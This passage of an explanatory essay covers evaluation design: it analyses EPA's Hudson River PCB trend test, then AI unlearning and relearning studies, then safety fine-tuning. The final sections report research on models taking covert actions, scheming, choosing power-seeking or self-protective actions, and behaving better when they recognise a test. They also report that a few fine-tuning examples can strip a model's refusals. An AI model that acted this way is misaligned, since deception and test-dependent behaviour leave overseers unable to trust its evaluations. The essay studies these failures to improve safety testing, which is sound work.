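EPA may mean that it will look for a statistically significant decline, since that is what it designed the monitoring to detect. In that case it would miss a true decline of 5% one time in five, and wrongly conclude that the river was recovering more slowly than that. It would also detect some declines well below 5%, so a significant result would not show that the rate was above 5%.

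Taken literally, the rule is much stricter, because the whole confidence interval has to lie above 5% to establish that the trend is greater than 5%. A river recovering at 7% a year, faster than the forecast required between its two targets, would meet that standard only 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time, EPA would wrongly conclude that the decline was below 5%.

If the true rate of decline is between 2 and 8% a year, EPA probably won't be able to tell from ten years of data whether it is above or below 5%. The monitoring is better at distinguishing a 5% decline from no decline, but if the true rate is 2.5%, there is a 42% chance that the data will rule out neither possibility.

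EPA may not apply the rule mechanically. It says it will run several analyses and weigh evidence from fish, water and sediment together. But it also says it has not chosen any rate of decline as the standard for judging the cleanup. So even if EPA concludes in 2027 that the rate is below 5%, that finding would not require any particular conclusion or action.

### New advice for the Lower Hudson

In April 2026, for the first time in 50 years, New York State eased its advice on eating fish from part of the Hudson. A state health official quoted in Weatherholtz (2026), *N.Y. Deems Some Hudson River Fish Safe to Eat*, said PCB levels in some of the fish had fallen enough to allow the change. Children and women who may become pregnant can now eat one meal a month of four species, including striped bass, according to FOX Weather's *New York relaxes restrictions for eating some fish in the Hudson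 River*. Most other people can eat up to four meals a month of certain species.

The new advice is good news for people who fish the river between Catskill and the southern tip of Manhattan, but it is weak evidence about the dredging's effect. The dredging took place upstream, above Troy, where anglers still had to return every fish to the water at the time of EPA's review. That review does not cover the Lower Hudson.

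Dredging could have helped downstream. EPA estimates that 94 to 150 kilograms of the PCBs that fish most readily accumulate flowed into the Lower Hudson each year before the dredging, and 34 to 101 kilograms a year afterwards. But the amount depends heavily on how much water the river carries, and the two ranges overlap. PCBs in the lower river also had decades to decline after the factories stopped discharging them, and without a control, we can't tell how far they would have fallen without dredging.

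A change in advice is also a poor measure of a trend. Officials change the advice when levels cross a threshold, so a slow decline that began in the 1980s and a fast one that began in 2016 could lead to the same announcement in 2026.

### Who has to prove what

When there are too few data, the verdict depends mostly on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose EPA had needed to judge the cleanup after six years. If it had presumed failure until the data showed a decline, it would have judged the cleanup a failure about 74% of the time even if the river was recovering at 5% a year. If it had presumed success until the data ruled out a 5% annual decline, it would have judged the cleanup a success equally often even if the river was not recovering.

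There is no neutral choice here, so the burden should depend on which mistake would do more harm. Let *p* be the probability that a cleanup is inadequate. Acting without waiting is better than never acting if

*p* × harm from leaving an inadequate cleanup alone > (1 − *p*) × cost of needless work

If leaving a failed cleanup alone would be three times as bad as dredging needlessly, more work is justified once *p*, the probability that the cleanup has failed, is above 25%. Demanding 95% confidence of failure before acting would make sense only if needless dredging were by far the worse mistake. Besides costing money, dredging stirs up PCBs and destroys habitat that crews then have to rebuild.

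Waiting is a third option, and it is worthwhile if the new data are likely to improve the decision enough to justify the delay. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 60% chance that a cleanup is inadequate, and that either mistake would cost $100 million. Acting now has an expected cost of 40% × $100 million, or $40 million. If the agency waits four years for a test that is right 80% of the time, the expected cost of a mistake falls to $20 million. Waiting also adds the harm done during those four years if the cleanup was inadequate and the agency later fixes it, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. If each year of delay does $5 million of harm, this adds about $10 million, for a total of about $30 million, and waiting is better. At $15 million a year, it adds about $29 million, for a total of about $49 million, and the agency should act now.

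The harm from waiting on the Hudson depends largely on whether people are eating the fish. EPA relies on the fishing ban and health advice to protect them until the river recovers, but it accepts that these are not fully effective because compliance is voluntary. GE's funding for the programme that tells people about the advice was due to run out at the end of 2025. The ban and advice don't protect mink and otters, and only about 20% of the small fish that EPA tested to judge the risk to mink met even the weaker of its two limits. An agency that wants more time should therefore spend more on protecting people in the meantime, since this makes waiting less harmful whatever it eventually concludes.

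### A verdict with a date

EPA was right to say that six years of fish data could not yet show whether the cleanup was working, instead of declaring success. But an agency can repeat that conclusion indefinitely, so it needs to set a date for reaching an answer and state what will happen if the data are still unclear by then.

EPA set a milestone of 30 September 2025 for addressing the problem of estimating the fish trend, planned a third round of sediment sampling for 2026, and promised an addendum to the review no later than 2027. The eighth year after dredging was already over when it signed the review in January 2025. The agency's regional administrator mentioned neither a newer ruling nor sediment results when Guerra (2026) interviewed him in October 2025 for *EPA management on Superfund site cleanup in Hudson Valley*.

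EPA did not specify any result that would commit it to a particular action. Commenters asked which rates of decline it would accept as "reasonably consistent" with the 2002 decision. EPA answered that the evaluation involves too many considerations for it to set criteria in advance.

This argument has some merit, because a single number could mislead if, for example, the fish became leaner. But flexibility also makes false findings more likely. EPA could calculate 24 trends, covering four kinds of fish in three sections of the river, with and without adjusting for fat. If none of them were really declining and each had a 2.5% chance of showing a significant decline by luck, the chance of at least one would be about 46% if they were independent. Many of these trends overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but people on either side could still choose a trend that supported their position.

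EPA could have named its main measure in 2025 and kept the others as supporting evidence. It could also have committed to a response for each possible result in 2027. If the data rule out a decline of 5% a year, it would begin planning further work. If they rule out zero decline but not 5%, it would keep monitoring and publish a new forecast. If they rule out neither, it would set one final date and say in advance which side will bear the burden of proof then. These thresholds are debatable, but people can debate them more honestly before anyone knows the results.

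### Looking more than once

Fixed dates also limit how often an agency tests the data. Suppose EPA tested the fish trend every year from the sixth to the tenth, using the usual 5% threshold each time, and announced the first significant result. If PCBs were neither rising nor falling, the chance of announcing a false trend would be about 14%, compared with 5% for a single test.

Early results that were statistically significant would also exaggerate the decline, as in other weak studies. After six years, an estimated decline has to exceed about 7.5% a year to be significant. If the true decline were 5% a year, forecast dates based on a significant estimate would be far too early.

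The simplest correction is to divide the 5% equally among the five tests, allowing 1% for each. This keeps the total risk of a false result at or below 5%, but it lowers the tenth-year test's chance of detecting a true 5% decline from 80% to 59%. A better plan is to allow 0.25% for each of the first four tests and 4% for the last. The tenth-year test would then have a 77% chance of detecting the decline, and the agency could still act early if the evidence became overwhelming.

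The correction applies to verdicts, so EPA can publish each year's fish data without it. Going from six years of data to eight would reduce the standard error by about a third, contrary to commenters' view that one or two more years were unlikely to make a difference. Readers could also see whether the estimate was stabilizing.

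## Unlearning in AI models: immediate success and later return

Unlike the Hudson cleanup, unlearning usually looks successful in the first tests. Failures tend to appear later, when someone trains the model a little further, perhaps for an unrelated purpose, and it starts answering the old questions again. In many of these cases, the knowledge probably never left the model, and the late failure usually doesn't mean that the unlearning wore off.

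### How approximate unlearning works

Exact unlearning means retraining the model from scratch without the forget set. Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model's weights to try to get close to the retrained model with a small fraction of the compute.

Ordinary training calculates how wrong the model is on each piece of data, a quantity called the loss, and changes the weights to reduce it. Many approximate methods do the opposite on the forget set, while training normally on other material so that the model doesn't lose everything else it knows. The developer adjusts the weights to minimise

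−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retained material)

where α sets how strongly to protect the retained material. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this method, which researchers call gradient difference, and two others. One of these trains the model on wrong answers. The other, RMU, disturbs the model's internal signals when it reads text on the unwanted topic. A model can meet any of these objectives while the information stays in its weights.

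### The score on the first day

Straight after the procedure, evaluators usually check that accuracy on the forget set is low and accuracy on retained knowledge is high.

The forgetting score and the retained score both depend heavily on the questions. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a model that unlearned facts in English. It passed the test of forgetting in English, Spanish and Italian, and in Hindi written in Roman letters, but failed when the same questions were in Hindi's own script. The retained score can also mislead. Peleg and colleagues made models unlearn the Challenger disaster, the loss of a US space shuttle in 1986. Every method seemed to work well on a narrow set of test questions, but most of the resulting models gave wrong answers or gibberish to an unrelated question that contained the word "Challenger".

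More tests on the first day would catch such faults, and so would a comparison with the retrained reference model. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, state the formal condition for a close match using two small numbers, ε and δ. For any result that a tester might look for,

P(result from unlearned model) ≤ e^ε × P(result from retrained model) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.001 and the retrained model has a 20% chance of showing some result, the unlearned model can have at most a 22.2% chance. When both numbers are zero, the two procedures are indistinguishable.

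Hsu and colleagues show that a model can meet a guarantee like this and still retain traces of the data it was meant to forget. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. For over 7% of the photographs to be forgotten, the unlearned model recognised slightly altered copies more often than the retrained model did. Accuracy on the original photographs would not have revealed this.

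### What the reference model costs

Researchers can train proper controls for small image classifiers. Each forget set needs its own reference model, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a university group can retrain one model without the birds, another without the trucks, and so on.

Large language models are harder to retrain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per model. These models were not meant to compete with the best of their size. A company that deleted data by retraining a much larger model would have to repeat a much larger training run for every request.

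When researchers invent the facts to be unlearned, as in TOFU, they can use the model from before it was taught those facts as a control, because it has certainly never seen them. But facts taught this way may be easier to remove. When Deeb and Roger retrained their unlearned models, knowledge from the original training came back almost completely, while randomly generated birthdays that they had added themselves mostly stayed forgotten under two of the three methods. So although a control is easiest to get with invented facts, tests that use them may be the least informative about real deletion requests.

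Even with a reference model, a small test can't show that unlearning has worked. Suppose the reference scores 25% and the unlearned model 27%, on 100 questions each. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +12 points. If the difference stayed at 2 points, an evaluator would need almost 1,200 questions per model to show by equivalence testing that the models are within 5 points of each other.

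### Lengthening the window without waiting

An unlearned model's weights don't change on their own, so waiting would not show whether the removed knowledge will return. An evaluator can instead run a relearning test, which trains the model further and measures how much of that knowledge returns. The test lengthens the evaluation window in training steps (single adjustments of the weights), and a few hours of it can stand in for years of possible later use.

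Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions on the forget set correctly before unlearning. A reference model that never saw the material gets 25%, which is what guessing gives with four options. The evaluator can calculate how much of the gap between them unlearning has closed:

share removed = (original − unlearned) / (original − reference)

The evaluator then gives all three models identical further training and asks the questions again.

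| | Original | Reference | Unlearned | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after unlearning | 80% | 25% | 27% | 96% |
| After further training | 80% | 30% | 70% | 20% |

The second row suggests that most of the knowledge was only hidden, although a developer who saw only the first row would report that 96% of it had gone. The unlearned model gained 43 points and the reference gained 5, so by difference-in-differences, the knowledge left behind accounts for 38 of the 43 points.

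Without the reference model, the evaluator would know only that the score had risen from 27% to 70%, which could have other explanations. If the reference had risen to 68% after the same training, the training would have taught the subject to almost any model, and the share removed would be 83%. The relearning test makes up for a short evaluation window, but it still needs a control.

Some researchers count how many steps a model needs to recover its old accuracy. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline. If a model recovers in 40 steps, we can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how long a model that never had the knowledge would take.

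### Was the knowledge only taught again?

The further training in a relearning test may teach the model the knowledge again. If an evaluator trains a model on the same facts it was meant to forget, a high score afterwards is weak evidence that the model had retained them.

Deeb and Roger, who ran their experiments at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered this by separating the facts they trained on from the facts they tested. They made Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, unlearn the answers to five groups of 157 questions each. Then they retrained it on four groups, going through those 628 questions up to six times, and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that are hard to infer from one another, such as the years of different events, so learning some of them should not help with the rest.

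They report the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from the original training, this was at least 88% for all three methods when unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent the knowledge from returning. In one case, Deeb and Roger used RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, and the forgotten dates still came back.

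The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing will score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean a score of about 70%, which is still 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

To check that the test facts were independent of the facts used in retraining, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned any of the invented birthdays. It never scored above 31.2%, so the retraining taught it very little about the birthdays in the test. They could not run this check on historical dates or virology, because no copy of Llama 3 existed that had never read about them. For those subjects, we have to rely on their judgement that the facts were independent.

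The researchers also tested whether retraining could recover knowledge they knew was still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, which are its successive stages of calculation. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide the answers. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. This is good evidence that the test works, but it doesn't cover every way of hiding a fact. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, exposing some might not expose the others. A high score after retraining is therefore stronger evidence that knowledge remains than a low score is that it has been removed.

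Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removing information entirely. If a company never lets anyone retrain its model, making the knowledge hard to reach might be enough. But anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and some companies let customers retrain private copies.

### Harmful and harmless retraining

In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), Yang, Kim and colleagues from Seoul National University and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy made two language models, each with 3 billion weights, unlearn facts about celebrities, then tested two kinds of further training. The harmful kind used 10% or 30% of the forget set, and they tested the models on the rest. The harmless kind used 1,000 examples of following ordinary instructions unrelated to the celebrities.

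Before unlearning, Llama 3.2 answered 92% of the questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 79%. Every method then reduced both models to 0%. The table covers five of the seven methods and shows accuracy on the forget set after retraining. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set without protecting anything else, NPO treats the forget set as examples of bad answers, and SSIUU is Yang and colleagues' own method.

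| Method | Llama, 10% of forget set | Llama, harmless training | Qwen, 10% of forget set | Qwen, harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% | 53% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 33% | 28% | 23% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% | 42% | 24% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 13% | 5% | 13% |

Immediately after unlearning, accuracy on the forget set was the same for every method. Accuracy on retained knowledge differed, but it did not reliably predict which method's unlearning would last. On Llama, NPO and RMU both scored about 78% on retained knowledge, but after retraining on 10% of the forget set, accuracy on the other 90% rose to 53% for RMU and only 18% for NPO. Even a user with no interest in celebrities could have partly undone any of these methods.

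Yang and colleagues looked inside the models for an explanation. They measured how much each neuron, meaning one of the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, pushes towards the forgotten answer:

influence = value of the neuron × change in the answer's probability per unit of that value

Unlearning mostly made other neurons counteract the ones that favour the old answer, instead of reducing those neurons' influence as erasure would. For example, suppose one neuron contributes +6 to the old answer before unlearning and +5 afterwards, while a second goes from 0 to −5. The answer disappears, but nearly everything that produced it is still there, and any training that disturbs the second neuron will bring it back. SSIUU adds a penalty for creating this kind of opposition.

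A lower score in the table is not necessarily better. Yang and colleagues' rule for when to stop unlearning uses 33% as the level of random guessing. If a model without the knowledge would score 33%, then a model at 0% must be avoiding the right answers, and a rise to 15% or 30% may only mean that it has partly stopped avoiding them. Harmless training never took Llama clearly above 33%, so those results are weak evidence that its knowledge returned. Gradient ascent's 64% and 68% are much harder to explain this way. SSIUU's 5% on Qwen may also be further than gradient difference's 28% from the score of a model that never knew the facts. Testing such a model after the same retraining would have settled this.

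### What makes harmless training bring knowledge back

BLUR, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, had suggested that the topic of the later training mattered most. A model that had unlearned Harry Potter recovered more of that knowledge after training on text about Harry Potter's character than after training on text about wizards in general, and it recovered least after training on meaningless filler text.

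*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this pattern to when BLUR measured recovery. BLUR measured it after one pass through each set of texts, but the sets differed in size, so the larger ones changed the model more times. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak. Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of training steps, measured recovery after each step and reported the highest score. The advantage of related topics largely disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the filler text produced about as much recovery as the passages about him.

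Their correction has its own weakness, because the highest of many noisy readings is usually too high. If a model's true score stayed at 30% and each of 20 independent readings had a typical error of 3 points, the highest would average nearly 36%. This bias matters little when comparing sets of texts with the same number of readings, but an evaluator who compares an unlearned model's peak with a single reading from a reference model will see a recovery that didn't happen.

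Yoon and colleagues then tested their own explanation, which is that sentences with the same form as the forgotten material bring it back. They scored the similarity of two sentences as

similarity = 1 − (single-character changes needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

Researchers made a model unlearn 10 of the 200 fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark, then tested whether it could still name them from details such as their place and date of birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, and its average similarity to the test questions was 0.23. The other contained questions that asked for names in the same form as the test but were about different authors, and its similarity was 0.45.

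Retraining on questions about different authors consistently restored more of what the model had forgotten than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same authors restored nothing even after many steps, while retraining on different authors restored the forgotten names after a few.

This result also counters the objection that the retraining taught the model the missing names again. The questions about different authors worked better than the questions about the same authors, even though they did not contain the missing names and the others often did. Nobody could guess the full name of an invented writer, so the retraining seems to have restored the model's ability to answer rather than supplied the answers.

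Rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning may be a remedy. When Yoon and colleagues did this, harmless retraining brought back less of the forgotten material, and the unlearning was faster and did less damage to other knowledge.

### A reference model that already knew

A retrained model is a sound control only if it has never had the knowledge. This condition can easily fail, as it did in *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which compared 12 methods for making an image classifier forget a class, such as the birds in CIFAR-10. One method was retraining without that class, but it started from a model that had already been trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of images, and had presumably learned there what birds look like.

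Their test involved no further training. They found the internal features that the original model used to recognise birds, and pushed the same features in the altered model towards their original values:

new value = altered value + 10 × (original value − altered value)

Then they let the rest of the altered model finish the calculation. On CIFAR-10, models from eight of the 12 methods recognised more than 80% of the birds again when the researchers did this in at least one of three layers. These included the retrained model, which had scored 0% before the test and scored between 96% and nearly 100% during it, depending on the layer.

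Jang and colleagues conclude that most unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of deleting it, and that retraining from an already trained model doesn't delete it either. The second conclusion makes the first hard to measure. SCRUB, a popular method, went from 6% to 100%, but the retrained control reached 99.6%. We therefore can't tell how much of the restored knowledge SCRUB should have removed and how much came from earlier training that nobody had tried to undo.

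The test itself may also have produced some of the correct answers. If a feature had the value 8 in the original model and 1 in the altered one, the formula sets it to 71, almost nine times its original strength. A model that had kept only a general ability to tell animals apart might respond to a signal that strong. One method, EU-K, which resets some of the model's layers, stayed at 0% in every layer. It may have removed the information about birds, or the reset layers may no longer respond to the original model's signals. To measure how much the test adds, the researchers would need a model trained from the start without any birds.

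### Ten methods beside a clean reference

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tested ten unlearning methods on three collections of photographs, using a matched reference for each forgotten class. After each model had forgotten a class, they briefly retrained only its final layer on artificial inputs rather than real photographs. Because this retraining included no pictures of the forgotten class, any ability to recognise it had to come from what the rest of the model could already do.

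The table shows average accuracy on the forgotten class after this retraining, for one type of network. Before retraining, the reference scored 0% in every case, and the four methods shown scored between 0% and about 8%.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 33% | 47% | 39% |
| SCRUB | 33% | 75% | 36% |
| DELETE | 95% | 61% | 34% |
| Bad Teacher | 96% | 97% | 44% |
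| SalUn | 81% | 36% | 23% |

The reference models had never seen the forgotten class, yet they came to recognise a third or more of its examples. A network that has learned to tell cars from ships has features that also help it recognise trucks. If all recovered accuracy were treated as hidden knowledge, even exact retraining would be judged to have failed at unlearning.

To compare models fairly, Dehghani and colleagues combine two numbers into a relearning score. *F* is the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, and *R* is 1 minus any fall in accuracy on the other classes:

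relearning score = 2*FR* / (*F* + *R*)

The second number matters because a model that labelled every photograph a truck would recognise all the trucks. With the CIFAR-10 averages, the formula gives about 0.96 for DELETE and 0.49 for the reference. The difference of 0.47 is evidence that DELETE left knowledge behind. For SCRUB, the difference from the reference is close to zero.

But SCRUB looked good on only two of the three collections, and on CIFAR-100 it was far worse than the reference. On TinyImageNet, the artificial inputs had shown no excess recovery in either SCRUB or DELETE. Dehghani and colleagues also ran an older test there that uses five real photographs of the forgotten class. This raised the reference to only 4%, while SCRUB reached 59% and DELETE 48%. So even if a method matches the reference on one relearning test, a different kind of retraining may still bring the class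 back.

### Methods that seem to last

Some unlearning methods have held up well under retraining. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers taught it about invented people, each with a portrait, then tried to make it forget the faces while keeping the written facts. Accuracy on questions about the portraits fell from 45.8% to 29.3%. It was 30.6% after they retrained the model on 20% of the forgotten visual data for five passes.

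Two rival methods did worse in the same test, where scores rose by 8.3 points with MMUnlearner and 4.3 with MANU. Wang and colleagues rank the methods by this rise, which makes MANU look better than it was because it had removed so little to begin with. Of what each method had removed, about 8% came back with the new method, 50% with MMUnlearner and 60% with MANU.

The result is encouraging, partly because the rivals' scores show that the retraining was strong enough to bring something back. But Wang and colleagues were testing their own method, and five passes is a short window. They also don't report how a model that had never seen the portraits would respond to the same retraining. That control would have taken little extra work, since they had to start with such a model. Without it, we can't tell whether 29.3% means the faces are gone or some of them remain.

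The best evidence of a lasting gap in a model's knowledge comes from keeping the material out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted a language model without knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon, so they filtered the data before training. They searched for suspicious terms and, in some versions, used a second program to identify which flagged documents were harmless. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. They also trained a model of the same design on the same amount of unfiltered text.

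This gave them something close to a retrained reference for a fairly large language model. They could apply other safeguards to the unfiltered model and compare it with the filtered ones under the same further training. The match is inexact because a keyword filter removes some harmless biology text and probably misses some of the text it targets.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the unwanted knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%. A model could therefore seem to have considerable knowledge of dangerous biology, or seem to relearn it, just by learning to favor long answers. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tested the models without showing them the choices.

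The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. According to O'Brien and colleagues, further training could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps. Training on harmless encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes harmful text.

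Ten thousand steps is a long evaluation window by the standards of this research, but a model that can learn biology at all could presumably learn this part of it with enough text and time. The filtered models could also answer well when O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant passage with the question. Circuit breaking helped with that weakness, but no combination they tried withstood both further training and supplied passages at once.

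Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer who receives a deletion request for a finished model. That developer has to choose between paying for a new training run and using an approximate method that might fail after the next round of training.

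## Safety fine-tuning: rare failures, later training and changed tests

The right control for safety fine-tuning is a copy of the model from just before the training, which developers can easily keep. But when a company announces that its chatbot has become safer, it often compares the new version with the previous release instead.

### Comparing one version with the next

A new version of a model usually differs from the old one in several ways. The developer may have started from a different base model (the model before safety training), used other data, added filters that screen replies, and rewritten the tests. If harmful replies become less common, any of these changes could be responsible. This is an uncontrolled before-and-after comparison, although the developer made most of the other changes itself.

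Suppose a company reports that harmful replies fell from 10% to 4% between versions, and then runs the comparisons it had left out.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 6% |
| New model before safety training | Not run | 5% |
| New model after safety training | Not run | 4% |

The old version scores 6% on the new test, so four of the six points of improvement came from the test being easier. Of the remaining two points, one came from the new base model and the other from the new safety training. A harder test could have hidden real progress in the same way.

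The last two rows contain the proper control. The developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one stage of training, then gives the safety training to one copy and not to another. The developer runs the same test on both copies with the same settings. However, the treated copy has also had more training overall. A third copy, trained for equally long on unrelated material, would show how much the extra training alone affects the results, as a placebo does in a drug trial.

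*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) compares OpenAI models with and without extra training to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran the study with OpenAI. With the extra training, the share of tests in which the model took covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. Because the researchers compared each model with itself, a new base model can't explain these falls.

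### Failures too rare for the test

Even a perfect control can't reveal a failure that neither copy of the model shows during the test. Testers typically send a model hundreds or thousands of queries. If they see no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is far too loose for a model that receives billions of queries a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information out of the same queries by estimating each query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing a harmful reply. A query that produced a safe reply once might produce a harmful one the next time. A tester can estimate this probability by asking the same query many times. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the tester can more quickly find the chance of one particular harmful sentence by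 multiplying the probabilities of its words, even if the model would produce that sentence only once in a billion attempts.

The probabilities vary enormously between queries, and much of the risk at large volumes comes from the few worst. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Q(100), for example, marks off the riskiest 1% of queries. Jones and colleagues found that for large *n*

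−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and *k* are positive numbers estimated from the ten riskiest test queries. A result called extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this pattern, because the largest values in many kinds of random sample follow one of a few standard shapes.

In an invented example with *k* ≈ 0.097, every tenfold increase in queries reduces the size of the probability's exponent by a fifth, so the probability rises from 10^−5 to 10^−4, then to 10^−3.2 and so on.

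| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest query gets a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,600 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 360 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 110 (forecast) |

A tester who collected one reply to each of 1,000 queries would have less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a harmful reply. If the pattern holds for all the queries and a million users asked one query each, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of them got a harmful reply.

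Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude models, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would cause a failure. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 test queries for 90,000 later ones were that accurate 86% of the time.

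However, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method tended to err on the side of caution, underestimating the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of focusing on the worst, underestimated it 72% of the time.

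In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers sampled whole replies and counted those that contained key information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-protective action under different background instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where the model had never chosen the bad action in testing. These forecasts were based on multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has a real task.

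None of the trials extended a forecast by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require a factor of a million. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same population as the test queries, much as a surrogate index assumes that past records resemble the new experiment. Real users find new uses for a model, and people who want harmful replies change their approach when it fails. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with queries from actual use, which would help with gradual changes in what people ask.

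### Safety training that later training weakens

Developers keep training models after safety fine-tuning, and customers often adapt a model to their own work. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that this further training could weaken a model's refusals. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) recounts their result that as few as ten harmful examples could make a model comply with over 90% of harmful requests while its general abilities stayed intact. Qi and colleagues also found that ordinary, harmless examples could weaken safety, which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) calls more alarming.

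A small amount of harmless training can undo safety fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) took models that complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test and trained them on 100 ordinary examples of following instructions. The researchers suspected that examples do damage when they push the weights in a direction opposed to the safety training. Even with the 100 examples that conflicted least in this way, the models then complied with more than 52% of the harmful requests under every form of safety training tested. Randomly chosen examples did more damage. As in a relearning test, the passage of time can't explain the harm, because only the extra training changed the weights.

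*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes several possible explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply, or depend on a small share of the weights. A model may also tend to return to what it learned from the far larger body of text in its original training. More than one of these explanations could be true, and each would make a good score on the first day a poor guide to how long the safety training will last.

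Apollo Research found much less erosion. After o4-mini's anti-scheming training, OpenAI trained it further on other abilities, such as coding. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, compared with 8.7% before the anti-scheming training, so only about 6% of the improvement was lost. The model also began to treat its safety principles slightly more as suggestions than as strict rules. The two results may differ because of the kind of safety training, the kind of later training or the behaviour measured, and these two studies can't separate those explanations.

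One proposed defence is to change how the later training works. *Learning to Stay Safe* uses adaptive regularization, which limits how much fine-tuning changes a model and adjusts that limit during training. Another is to choose the training data more carefully. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* scores each example by how much it degrades safety, which would let a developer leave out the worst ones. The results in *When Safety Routing Breaks* give some reason to doubt that selection alone is enough, though a better score might pick better examples. Apollo Research suggests mixing safety training with the other training instead of completing it first.

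To evaluate any of these defences, a developer should train two copies of the same safe checkpoint on the same new material, one with the defence and one without. The developer should then compare how safe each copy is and how well it learned the new task, because a defence that stopped the weights from changing would preserve safety but also prevent the model from learning the task.

### Models that recognise a test

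A model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. This is a particular problem for training against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. A model that had only learned to hide its scheming better would pass the same tests as one that had stopped.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how researchers gave models written principles, such as taking no covert actions and reporting violations, and taught them to reason about these principles before acting. The researchers hoped that a model that understood a general rule would apply it in unfamiliar situations, instead of learning to avoid the specific misdeeds covered in training.

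Both models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers could look for remarks about being tested. After the training, these remarks rose from 2.3% to 4.5% of samples in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini.

To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed the thought that the situation was a test, and less common when they added it. Awareness therefore caused some of the good behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the overall improvement it caused.

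We can calculate an upper limit on how much of the fall in covert actions was due to the models' stated awareness of being tested. If every additional sample in which o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, that would explain 2.2 points of its 12.6-point fall, or 17%. For o4-mini, it would explain 4.6 points of 8.4, or 55%. The real shares are probably much lower, because most samples had no covert action even before the training. The limit doesn't cover any cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

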